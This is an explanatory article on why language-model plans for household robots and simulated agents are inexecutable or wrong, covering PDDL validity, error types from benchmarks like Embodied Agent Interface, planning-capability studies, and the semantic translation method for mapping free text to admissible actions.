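# Why language models generate actions that cannot be executed or are wrong, and how these failures are corrected

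## How a language model's output becomes an action

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, and it produces sentences by drawing one fragment after another. Since about 2022, researchers have also used these models to choose actions for household robots, characters in simulated homes and other software. The model proposes a sequence of actions, called a plan, and a separate system carries it out.

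A language model's plan can fail in two ways. An action may be impossible to carry out, because the system executing it does not recognise it or because the conditions it requires are not met. The plan may also fail to complete the task even though every action runs. Correcting one failure can make the other worse. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) made more of their models' plans executable, but human judges rated the plans as less correct.

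### From text to movement

The process starts with a prompt that contains the instruction, usually an example of a finished plan or a list of the available actions, and often a description of the environment's current *state*, such as where the objects are and which doors are open. Some systems leave the state out. Huang and colleagues gave their models only the name of a task and one worked example of a different task, so the prompt had no information about whether a fridge was open or shut.

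The model returns text, and an ordinary program called a parser tries to match that text against the *action interface*, the fixed set of actions, with their arguments and format, that the environment accepts. Huang and colleagues used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open", and wrote a short English template for each. The parser turns "walk to living room" into `[WALK] <living_room> (1)`, where the number identifies one object among several of the same kind. A person would understand "I first walk to the bedroom" to mean much the same as "walk to bedroom", but the parser cannot convert it because it fits no template. An action that belongs to the interface is *admissible*, even if it cannot succeed in the current state. Combining the 42 actions with the objects they can take gave 47,522 admissible steps.

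Another system, such as a controller or simulator, then carries out the action and fills in details the text leaves out. Huang and colleagues assume a low-level controller that can already perform a step like "grab cup", so the language model does not decide how the fingers close. In VirtualHome, the simulator selects which hand to use, where to stand and which object to act on. If a program switches on a computer and then types on a keyboard, the simulator looks for a keyboard beside that computer, not one in another room. After an action, some systems add the new state to the prompt and ask the model for the next action. Others run the whole plan without calling the model again.

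Physical robots work the same way. Their action interface is a list of *skills*, short behaviours that the robot can already perform, such as picking up a sponge. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known robot systems, SayCan and Code as Policies, as using a language model to arrange a given set of primitive skills into a sequence.

Simulators accept commands with stricter arguments. Ai2's *object state changes* documentation describes OpenObject, a command in the household simulator AI2-THOR that takes an object's identifier and a number from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The command is admissible for any object that can open, but it fails if the moving door hits something, and the door then returns to its previous position.

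Software tools also accept some text and reject the rest. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write an input file for a planning program, which then searched for the plan. Given a puzzle about stacking blocks and no example file, GPT-4 produced a file that looked well formed but had two faults. It used a term, `empty`, that the planner's rules did not define, and it omitted the fact that one of the blocks stood on the table. The undefined term is an error of admissibility. The missing fact is a different kind of error, because a planner that accepted the file would have been working on a different puzzle from the one in the prompt. When the prompt included one example of a correct file, the planner accepted GPT-4's file and found a solution.

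### What makes a plan valid

Researchers in automated planning had precise terms for describing actions long before language models existed. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) uses *preconditions* for when an action can be executed and *effects* for what happens when it is. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a simulated kitchen. The action "grab" has two preconditions, that the agent's hands are empty and that the object can be grabbed, and one effect, that the agent is holding the object.

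The usual notation for such rules is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. It splits a planning problem in two. A domain file holds the general rules, that is, the actions with their preconditions and effects. A problem file holds one particular case: the objects, the initial state and the goal. A single domain file can therefore serve any number of problems. A rule for taking something out of a container might look like this:

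```
(:action grab-from
  :parameters (?thing ?container)
  :precondition (and (near ?container) (in ?thing ?container)
                     (open ?container) (hand-free))
  :effect (and (holding ?thing)
               (not (in ?thing ?container))
               (not (hand-free))))
```

Words with a question mark are blanks, which a planner fills with actual objects.

Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, define formally what it means for a plan to work. Their definitions also cover numbers, time and simultaneous actions; for a plain sequence of actions they come down to very little. Treat a state *s* as the set of facts that are true in it, so that anything absent from the set is false. Let *s*₀ be the initial state, *G* the set of facts that make up the goal, and ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ the plan. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions Pre(*a*), a set Add(*a*) of facts that it makes true and a set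 Del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. Then:

- Each action changes the state by the rule *s*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₋₁ \ Del(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ Add(*a*ᵢ): remove the deleted facts, then put in the added ones.
- The plan is executable if Pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n*: each action finds its preconditions true in the state that the earlier actions have left.
- The plan is valid if it is executable and *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ: the final state contains everything the goal requires.

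A plan written as text is *executable* if every action is admissible and has its preconditions met when the plan reaches it. The plan is *correct* if carrying it out achieves the task the person asked for. A valid plan is correct only to the extent that *G* matches the request, and people seldom state everything they want.

### Putting the milk on the table

Suppose an agent is told to "put the milk on the table". The milk is in a closed fridge, and the agent is standing in the doorway, empty-handed. It carries things in one hand and opens and closes doors with the other. Its action interface has five templates: *walk to X*, *open X*, *close X*, *grab X from Y* and *put X on Y*. The agent must be near something to open or close it. To put the milk on a surface, it must be holding the milk and be near that surface. The goal is a single fact, on(milk, table).

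| Plan | Text from the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text plan | Get the milk out, then pop it on the table for everyone. | The parser finds no admissible action, and nothing happens. |
| Closed-fridge plan | walk to fridge; grab milk from fridge; walk to table; put milk on table | Every step is admissible. The grab fails because the fridge is closed. |
| Counter plan | walk to fridge; open fridge; grab milk from fridge; close fridge; walk to counter; put milk on counter | All six steps run. The milk ends up in the wrong place. |
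| Full plan | walk to fridge; open fridge; grab milk from fridge; close fridge; walk to table; put milk on table | All six steps run, and the milk is on the table. |

Under the formal definition, the closed-fridge plan fails at the grab. The state after the walk is {near(fridge), in(milk, fridge), hand-free}, but the grab also requires open(fridge). The full plan adds open(fridge) at its second step, so the grab works. The final state is {near(table), on(milk, table), hand-free}, which contains the goal.

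If the model had left "close fridge" out of the full plan, the plan would still be valid by these rules, because the goal doesn't require the fridge to be closed. But the food inside would slowly get warm. This is a *latent failure*, an error that violates no precondition and raises no error message but still spoils the result.

### How researchers measure the two properties

Much of the early measurement took place in *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), a simulator of six furnished homes in which an animated character can act out programs. Paid online workers described everyday activities and then translated the descriptions into programs, using graphical blocks designed for teaching children to code. They had to include steps that people normally leave unsaid, such as sitting down on the sofa before watching television from it. The workers produced 2,821 programs with an average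 of 11.6 steps.

Executability is easier to test than correctness. A simulator or a symbolic checker parses each action in order, checks whether its preconditions hold in the current state and, if they do, updates the state. The score is the share of plans that run to the end, which doesn't measure whether they accomplish the task. Puig and colleagues point out that an empty program is always executable. One of their baselines ignored the instruction and returned a random program from the training data. All of its programs ran, but on average only 7% of their steps matched the correct program.

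The score also depends on how much the simulator checks. VirtualHome lets an agent wash something without holding a cleaning tool, as Li and colleagues note, while BEHAVIOR, another household simulator, requires one. The 2018 version of VirtualHome placed missing objects in the home before running a program that mentioned them, so a plan to fetch milk could succeed in a house that had none. A simulator can also fail to run valid programs. The 2018 version animated only the 12 most frequent actions, so it could not run most of the programs that people had written for real activities.

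A goal check then compares the outcome of the run with a formal goal. The counter plan would fail this check. Li and colleagues report how often action sequences from 18 language models ran and how often they reached the goal. In VirtualHome, 81.3% of GPT-4o's sequences ran and 71.5% reached the goal. Their evaluation also gives partial credit for goals with several parts.

Goals can be hard to write down. Some tasks leave no trace in the final state. The cat may be unchanged after "pet the cat", so Li and colleagues include the touch itself in the goal, and 162 of their 801 VirtualHome goals are actions of this kind. Other tasks have many acceptable outcomes, such as when any apple can go into any jar. A goal check also does not detect a failure to meet a requirement that was left out of the goal, such as that the fridge be closed.

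Human raters can judge tasks for which no formal goal exists. Huang and colleagues showed ten annotators plans for 88 tasks, in shuffled order and without naming the method that produced each plan. The annotators answered yes or no to whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario". This wording is lenient, so a rater who pictures an open fridge may well accept the closed-fridge plan. Raters also sometimes passed plans that skipped obvious steps or merely reworded the request, such as a plan for "go to sleep" whose only step was "go to bed".

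The raters accepted only 70% of even the human-written plans for VirtualHome, partly because its limited vocabulary prevents some tasks from being fully expressed. In an earlier check by Puig and colleagues, workers similarly judged 64% of a sample of 100 programs complete. A model's correctness score on these tasks means little without the human score for comparison.

Ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare a plan with one that a person wrote instead. The standard measure is the *longest common subsequence*, or LCS, which is the largest number of steps that appear in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer plan. If the full plan above is the human reference, the closed-fridge plan, which cannot run, shares four steps with it and scores 4/6, or 0.67. The counter plan, which puts the milk in the wrong place, also shares four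 steps and gets the same score. A good alternative plan, in which the agent carries the milk to the table first and then walks back to close the fridge, has seven steps, shares five with the reference, and scores 0.71, barely more than the two failures.

Even competent planners can write programs for the same task that overlap little. Puig and colleagues compared 69 human programs for making coffee and found an average normalised longest common subsequence (LCS) of 0.26 between pairs. For 42 programs labelled "clean", the average was 0.04. In the VirtualHome data, the highest overlap Huang and colleagues could find between two people's programs for the same task was 0.489, and most tasks have only one human program to compare against.

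There is some evidence that LCS follows human judgement, but only for programs that score 0.5 or more. Puig and colleagues had workers rate 40 simulated performances of such programs and found that the ratings broadly agreed with LCS. The average scores that Huang and colleagues report for language models are all below 0.35, where LCS and human ratings can move in opposite directions. When they converted their models' free text into admissible actions, the overlap with human programs, as measured by LCS, rose for both of the models they converted, while the human ratings fell.

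## The errors language models make when they plan, and their causes

Embodied Agent Interface, a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues, categorizes each failure by what was wrong with the plan, because a success rate shows only how often plans fail.

### Types of error

The table below illustrates the benchmark's categories with invented examples based on the milk task from the previous section. Some examples show only part of a plan. An *affordance* is something an agent can do with an object in its current state. An affordance error is an attempt to do something the object does not allow.

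| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | Sure! I'd start by fetching the milk. | The parser finds no action in the text. |
| Invented object or action | pour milk | The action interface has no "pour". |
| Wrong number of arguments | put milk | The template also needs a surface. |
| Affordance error | open table | Tables do not open. |
| Missing step | walk to fridge; grab milk from fridge | No step opens the fridge. |
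| Additional step | open fridge; open fridge; grab milk from fridge | The fridge is already open. |
| Wrong order | open fridge; close fridge; grab milk from fridge | The door should close after the grab. |
| Unmet goal | the counter plan | Every step runs, but the milk is not on the table. |

A parser with a list of valid names can detect the errors in the top three rows before the plan runs. The other errors depend on the objects and their state, and an unmet goal can be detected only after the whole plan has run.

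### How often the errors occur

Li and colleagues tested 18 language models, released between December 2023 and September 2024, in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The VirtualHome set had 338 instructions, with plans averaging 8.8 steps. The BEHAVIOR set had 100 tasks averaging 14.6 steps. To find out where planning broke down, the researchers tested four abilities separately and used existing data or ordinary software for the rest of the process. The Embodied Agent Interface project page illustrates the abilities with an instruction to clean several things, including a fridge, with a rag:

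- *Goal interpretation* turns the instruction into a formal goal, such as fridge number 97 having no stains.
- *Subgoal decomposition* lists intermediate states, such as the rag being wet and the fridge being open. A search program then fills in the actions.
- *Action sequencing* produces the actions themselves, such as grasping the rag, soaking it and cleaning the fridge.
- *Transition modelling* produces the rules. Soaking, for example, requires the agent to hold the rag beside a running tap, and its effect is a wet rag.

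In the study, the rate of trajectory feasibility errors, which are faults in the steps of a plan, was 45.2%, with missing steps at 19.5% and additional steps at 14.2%. The study tested 2024 models, and the rates varied widely between models and simulators. The next table gives the action sequencing results for GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

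| Share of plans (%) | GPT-4o, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, VirtualHome | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented object or action | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong number of arguments | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Affordance error | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Missing step | 15.1 | 36.0 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| Additional step | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
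| Wrong order | 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ran to the end | 81.3 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| Reached the goal | 71.5 | 47.0 | 65.2 | 81.0 |

Missing steps were GPT-4o's main problem in both simulators, and they were more than twice as common in BEHAVIOR as in VirtualHome. BEHAVIOR's longer tasks probably explain only part of this difference. Small error rates compound over a long plan, but the two simulators also enforce different rules. o1-preview missed few steps in BEHAVIOR, but it did worse than GPT-4o in VirtualHome, largely because its output more often failed to parse or named things that did not exist.

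Plans with additional steps can often still be executed. In the subgoal tests on VirtualHome, 24.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained an additional step, but only 8.0% of all its answers failed to run. At least 16.6% of its answers therefore contained an additional step and still ran.

Newer scores on the benchmark come from a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2025. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without examples or extra training, reached the goal in 67.6% of VirtualHome tasks and 72.0% of BEHAVIOR tasks. The winning team reached it in 82.6% and 98.0%. The organisers used a hidden set of 4,745 new instructions, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

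The winners further trained small open models on answers that the benchmark's own checker had approved. Their BEHAVIOR model had 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. If a model that small can come close to a perfect score, many of the earlier failures probably came from unfamiliarity with one simulator's rules and format rather than a general inability to plan. VirtualHome was harder. The winners' lowest score there was 65.4 out of 100, for goal interpretation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.8. The next round of the competition, Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026* (2026), uses only VirtualHome.

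Other 2026 results are lower. *ReCAPA* (2026), a system that tries to correct errors before they spread through a plan, scored 77.0% on BEHAVIOR action sequencing. The paper lists o1-preview among the models ReCAPA outperforms, but Li and colleagues had measured o1-preview at 81.0%. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) reports success rates between 14.4% and 35.7% for action sequencing in VirtualHome. Scores on this benchmark evidently depend a good deal on the model and the set-up, so a single figure should not be taken as a measure of what language models in general can do.

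### Wording that does not match the interface

The same type of error can have different causes. A model that plans to take milk from a closed fridge may lack the rule that the door must be open. It may have the rule but have lost track of whether the door is open. Or it may have generated the first plausible sequence without searching for one that works. Four causes account for most of the errors in the table: mismatched wording, preconditions that people leave unsaid, losing track of the state, and weak search.

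The simplest error is mismatched wording, which occurs because a language model learns many ways to express an action but the parser accepts only one. Listing the valid actions in the prompt helps, but not always. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tested agents trained on records of successful runs by renaming the actions in a shopping site and a simulated home. Some agents kept using the old names, such as "click" and "go to", even though the valid actions were listed and an error message followed each attempt. They got stuck in loops. These agents had learned specific action names along with the task, so training can remove this error in one environment and cause it in another.

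### Preconditions that people leave unsaid

People rarely write down what their readers can fill in, so obvious facts appear in text less often than surprising ones. Researchers call this distortion *reporting bias*. A model trained to predict such text tends to leave out the same facts. Bao and colleagues give the example of "put the milk in the fridge", which omits walking to the fridge, opening its door and having a free hand. A simulator needs instructions for all of these, even though a person doesn't.

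Reporting bias also affects the goals that models write. When Li and colleagues gave the models the task "serve a meal", every model wrote a goal in which the chicken was on the table. The correct goal has the chicken on a plate, but people say "put the chicken on the table". For "cleaning sneakers", every model left out the requirement that the shoes be on the floor. Because of such errors, a plan can run without failing and still leave the chicken on the table instead of on a plate.

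The tests in which models wrote the rules themselves partly support this explanation. The models tended to leave facts about an object's state out of preconditions, as we would expect from reporting bias. But they also put too many spatial relations into preconditions and too few into effects, which reporting bias does not obviously explain.

If unstated preconditions cause errors, stating them should help. The team that came second in the NeurIPS competition had a model read logs of failed plans and turn them into general rules for the prompt, such as "open anything closed before interacting with it". Bao and colleagues credit explicit rules and checklists like these with large reductions in missing steps and affordance errors. The team's final score is weaker evidence that the rules help, because the team also picked the best of several answers from three families of models.

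However, reporting bias cannot explain every missing step. The action sequencing test gives the model the rules for what each action requires and changes, so a model that omits a step has failed to apply a rule it was given.

### Losing track of the state

Applying a rule requires knowing which facts are true when each action is taken. A planning program stores these facts and updates them after every action. A language model that writes a whole plan at once has only the text so far, so it must infer the facts from the initial state and the earlier steps, such as whether a fridge is open at step nine.

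Additional steps are the clearest sign that a model has failed to track what earlier steps in its plan changed. Li and colleagues found plans that opened the same box twice or carried out an action for a goal that an earlier step had already achieved. In other plans, a sitting or lying agent began its next task without standing up. Reporting bias may also contribute to this omission, since people seldom mention standing up.

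Both GPT-4o and o1-preview had the rules, but GPT-4o missed a step in 36% of its BEHAVIOR plans and o1-preview in 6%. The most likely reason is that o1-preview works through intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it record what has changed. This suggests that keeping track of what has changed matters, but the comparison is not conclusive because the two models differ in other ways and the same reasoning would also help with search.

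### Weak search

A model can represent the rules and the state correctly and still fail to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Planning programs search for one by trying an action, working out its consequences and going back if it doesn't lead to the goal. A language model that writes out a plan without this search settles on each action as it writes it.

In *Prime the search*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which objects block one another. In one example, a robot must bring wine and a can of Coke to a counter, but a door is closed and a grill takes up the space on the counter. The robot has to open the door, move the grill, put down the drinks and then return the grill. The researchers found that models often planned to pick up an object even though another was in the way, unless the prompt first asked them to list the likely difficulties.

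Earlier planners failed partly because their prompts left out which objects blocked which paths, since only a program that plans the robot's movements can work that out. Lee and colleagues added these facts to the prompt. If none of the model's plans works, their system uses the partial plans as the starting point for a search that can try actions the model did not generate. On six problems, the system did better than earlier language-model planners and than search without a language model.

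### The claim that language models cannot plan

Some researchers drew the stronger conclusion that language models do not plan at all. Much of their evidence comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of formal planning problems. Many of these problems use Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A later revision of the paper evaluated GPT-4, which did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests.

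The researchers attributed these errors to *approximate retrieval*, in which a model assembles an answer from remembered text that resembles the problem, without working through the rules. They tested this with Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules and solutions of the original puzzle but replaces the usual names with unrelated words. A system that works from the rules should do equally well on both versions, but ordinary language models did consistently badly on the renamed one.

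Reasoning models plan better than earlier language models but still fail often. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models, using "LRM" for large reasoning model. On problems with random strings for names, and without a worked example, an o1 model solved 224 of 600 (37.3%), taking an average of 111 seconds per problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

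The case against the models was serious even if they could solve some problems. A model that solves a puzzle in familiar words but fails it in unfamiliar ones must be relying on the words, and a user cannot know when that will matter. A planning program can also guarantee that any plan it returns is valid, which a language model cannot. The sceptics did not think language models were useless for planning, and some of them proposed LLM-Modulo, which *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes as combining a language model with formal verifiers.

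### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains, or types of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. These tasks are far harder than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems go up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

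Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A plan received credit only if a program called VAL found it valid. VAL is a *sound verifier*, which means it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the formal rules it is given.

For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners for up to 30 minutes per task. They then repeated the experiment with every action, predicate and object name replaced by a random string. (A predicate names a property or relation, such as "on".) This *obfuscation* does not affect a conventional planner.

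| System | Tasks solved out of 360, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a standard conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1's results fit the sceptics' account, since it solved a few tasks with meaningful names and none without them. The account does not fit the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more tasks than any of the conventional planners and dropped only from 245 solved tasks to 231 when the names were random.

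Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and it may have remembered methods for solving them. It never identified the other four. But the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained most of its success on the disguised tasks, the number should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

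Changing names still reduces the number of problems models solve, by an amount that depends on the model. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions and DeepSeek-R1 about 40%. Debnath and colleagues found a drop of similar size in October 2026. They renamed Blocksworld predicates step by step without changing the puzzle, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model they tested never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. Renaming alone can therefore cause errors that look like poor planning.

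Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains where a plan repeats a simple pattern, and worse in domains that need more search. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, while the best conventional planner solved 38. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a well-known method that needs little search. Across Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner cannot come out, and Rovers, where several vehicles must share the work, it solved 31 of 90 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. The trend has exceptions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat every conventional planner in Floortile, a painting puzzle that restricts how the robots move.

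The models also use much more computing power than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically needed seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of text). The study accepted any valid plan, however long, but Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners are still clearly ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

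The general claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Debnath and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that leading models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of a demanding set of planning problems. The sceptics' narrower points about guarantees, cost and the models' sensitivity to names still hold.

### When nobody writes out the rules

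The PDDL tasks supply every rule, a complete description of the initial state and an exact goal, but a household robot gets only a short instruction and a camera view. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark that tests how an agent performs when it has to infer the missing information.

DynAfford uses the AI2-THOR simulator. In about half of its tasks, everything is ready. In the others, the instruction is the same, but a cloth or plate is dirty, or the microwave is in use. An agent told to put a cloth in a drawer should notice that the cloth is dirty and wash it first. An agent that finds the microwave in use should wait.

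The agents almost never managed this. In rooms they had not seen in training, the strongest existing agent, CAPEAM, completed 37.05% of the ordinary tasks and 1.41% of those with an unstated obstacle. LLM-Planner, which uses a language model to write its plans, completed 4.77% of the ordinary tasks and none of those with an obstacle. CAPEAM's drop shows how much a literal reading of the instruction leaves out. But CAPEAM is not a general-purpose language model, and the researchers gave it the correct list of subgoals, so its results don't show whether a strong language model would have thought of washing the cloth.

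Chen and colleagues then added a module, also called ADAPT, that checks whether certain objects are usable before the agent acts on them. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the camera view with pictures of the object in usable and unusable states. If the object is not usable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning, and the agent returns to its original action. In one task, CAPEAM had to heat an egg in an occupied microwave. Without ADAPT, it turned back and forth until it failed after 797 steps, even though the microwave had become free. It waited and finished the task in 206 steps when it used ADAPT.

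Another comparison separates errors in perceiving the state from errors in planning. On a set of tasks with obstacles, CAPEAM alone completed 6.15%, CAPEAM with ADAPT completed 27.69%, and a simple rule-based version that read the true state directly from the simulator completed 46.15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is perceiving the state, not planning. The rise from 27.69% to 46.15% supports this, but more than half of the tasks failed even with perfect information, so perception errors cannot explain every failure. The test was also probably small, since all three percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 65. On the full set of such tasks in unseen rooms, ADAPT raised CAPEAM's success rate only from 1.41% to 3.65%, but it raised the rate of another agent, FILM, from 1.82% to 10.75%.

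The general-purpose model in these experiments was GPT-4o. When it judged the objects in place of a small model trained to do so, CAPEAM did no better in the unseen rooms than it had without ADAPT. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models do much better at acting in simulated environments. *Embodied-BenchForge* (September 2026) reports success rates of 83.18% for GPT-5.5 and 77.73% for Claude Opus 4.7 on its interactive tasks, though people still scored higher. Smaller models often did better on the benchmark's questions than on its tasks. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, answered 55.91% of the questions correctly but completed only 5% of the tasks.

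For the strongest models, weak search is no longer the main cause of failure when the rules, the state and the goal are all written down, although it still causes failures in puzzles like Sokoban. Mismatched wording is largely avoidable in an interface the model knows, but can return when the interface changes. The harder problems are preconditions that nobody has stated and facts that the agent must discover for itself. *EmbodiedLab* (October 2026) directly tests whether agents can discover such facts. Its agents operate a robot at a laboratory bench, which they see through three cameras, and must act to learn what they need to know. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 41.4% overall, GPT-6 Astra 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol 25.7%.

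## Semantic translation of free text into allowed actions

Mismatched wording is the easiest planning error to correct, because doing so requires only a list of the allowed actions. *Semantic translation* replaces each step a language model writes with the allowed action closest in meaning. When Huang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3's household plans in 2022, the share that could be executed rose from 7.79% to 73.05%, but the share that human raters judged correct fell from 77.86% to 66.13%.

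Software tools now usually rely on *constrained decoding*, which prevents the model from generating invalid text. This guarantees that an action is well formed, but the action can still be wrong.

### How the translation works

The method uses two language models and trains neither of them. A planning model, such as GPT-3, writes the steps. A much smaller translation model turns each phrase into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings have similar lists. Huang and colleagues computed the embeddings of all 47,522 admissible actions in advance, so the translation added little computing time. The procedure has five steps:

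1. Compare the name of the new task with the names of 204 tasks that already have human-written plans, and put the most similar task and its plan in the prompt. For "apply lotion", the most similar task was "shave".
2. Have the planning model write the next step, and only that step, several times. The researchers tried 1 and 10 samples.
3. Embed each sampled phrase and score it against every admissible action.
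4. Add the action with the highest score to the plan, and append it to the prompt in place of the model's own phrase.
5. Return to step 2, unless the best score is below a threshold *ε*, more than half of the samples are empty, or the plan has reached its maximum length.

The score has two parts. Let *â* be a sampled phrase, *a* an admissible action and *f* the function that produces embeddings. The first part is the *cosine similarity* of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated:

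*C*(*f*(*â*), *f*(*a*)) = *f*(*â*) · *f*(*a*) / (‖*f*(*â*)‖ ‖*f*(*a*)‖)

The second part measures how probable the phrase was under the planning model. It is the average log probability of the phrase's *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*P*(*â*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁)

The procedure then selects the action *a* that maximises

max over *â* of [ *C*(*f*(*â*), *f*(*a*)) + *β* · *P*(*â*) ]

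with the weight *β* set to 0.3. A log probability is never above zero, so the second part only lowers the score, and it lowers it most for improbable phrases. Without it, an odd phrase that happened to match an admissible action exactly would beat a likely phrase that matched a little less well.

Appending the translated action keeps the rest of the plan consistent with what the agent will do. For example, the model may write "take the milk to the table" when the closest admissible action is "grab milk from fridge". If the model continued from its own words, it would probably have the agent put the milk down next, while the agent was still at the fridge. With "grab milk from fridge" in the plan instead, the model can add the walk to the table.

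### One step of the milk task

In this example, an agent must put the milk on the table and is already at the closed fridge. The prompt ends with "walk to fridge", and the planning model produces three phrases for the next step. The numbers below are invented.

| Sampled phrase | *P* | Similarity to "open fridge" | Similarity to "grab milk from fridge" | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get the milk out of the fridge | −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.86 − 0.15 = 0.71 |
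| open the refrigerator door | −0.9 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.93 − 0.27 = 0.66 |
| pour a glass of milk | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 − 0.36 = 0.26 |

"Grab milk from fridge" has the highest score, 0.71, but the grab fails because the door is closed. With *β* at 0, "open fridge" would have scored highest, with 0.93 against 0.86 for the runner-up, but only by luck, since no number in the table depends on whether the door is open.

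The result also depends on the threshold *ε*, for which Huang and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.4 this plan continues, but at 0.8 it ends with the agent standing in front of the fridge. A threshold of 0.8 is strict because even a phrase identical to an admissible action scores below it if *P* is under −0.67, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 51%.

### More plans ran, and raters accepted fewer

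Huang and colleagues ran the plans for 88 tasks that were not in the example set. They used all seven VirtualHome homes and had ten raters judge the plans. Codex, the second large model whose plans they translated, is related to GPT-3 and was trained on computer code.

| Source of the plans | Executable (%) | Judged correct (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.40 | 29.25 | 4.24 |
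| Codex 12B | 18.07 | 64.87 | 7.22 |
| Codex 12B, translated | 78.57 | 54.88 | 7.13 |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.79 | 77.86 | 9.72 |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73.05 | 66.13 | 7.36 |
| People | 100.00 | 70.05 | 9.66 |

Most of the executable plans from GPT-2, the smallest model in the table, were copies of the example in the prompt, which belonged to a different task. These copies ran because the example was a valid program. The larger models attempted the new task in their own words, which the parser usually rejected. As a result, GPT-2 appears to write more executable plans than GPT-3 does without translation.

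Translation still clearly increased the share of usable plans. Only about 8% of GPT-3's untranslated plans ran, so at most that share could both run and be correct. Huang and colleagues also measured the share of plans that ran and that at least 70% of the raters accepted. Translation raised this share, but it stayed well below the 65.91% for human-written plans.

The size of the fall in correctness is less certain. It was 11.7 percentage points for GPT-3 and 10.0 for Codex, but the ten raters disagreed so much that each average has a standard error of 5 to 8 points. A fall of this size in one model could be due to chance, so the similar falls in both models are better evidence, though the same raters may have judged both. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its executability and its overlap with human programs, not by its correctness.

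Removing one part of the method at a time shows what produced the gain in executability:

| Version | Codex 12B, executable (%) | GPT-3 175B, executable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.57 | 73.05 |
| A fixed example instead of the most similar one | 50.86 | 60.82 |
| Translation only after the whole plan is written | 55.19 | 40.10 |
| No translation | 31.49 | 36.04 |

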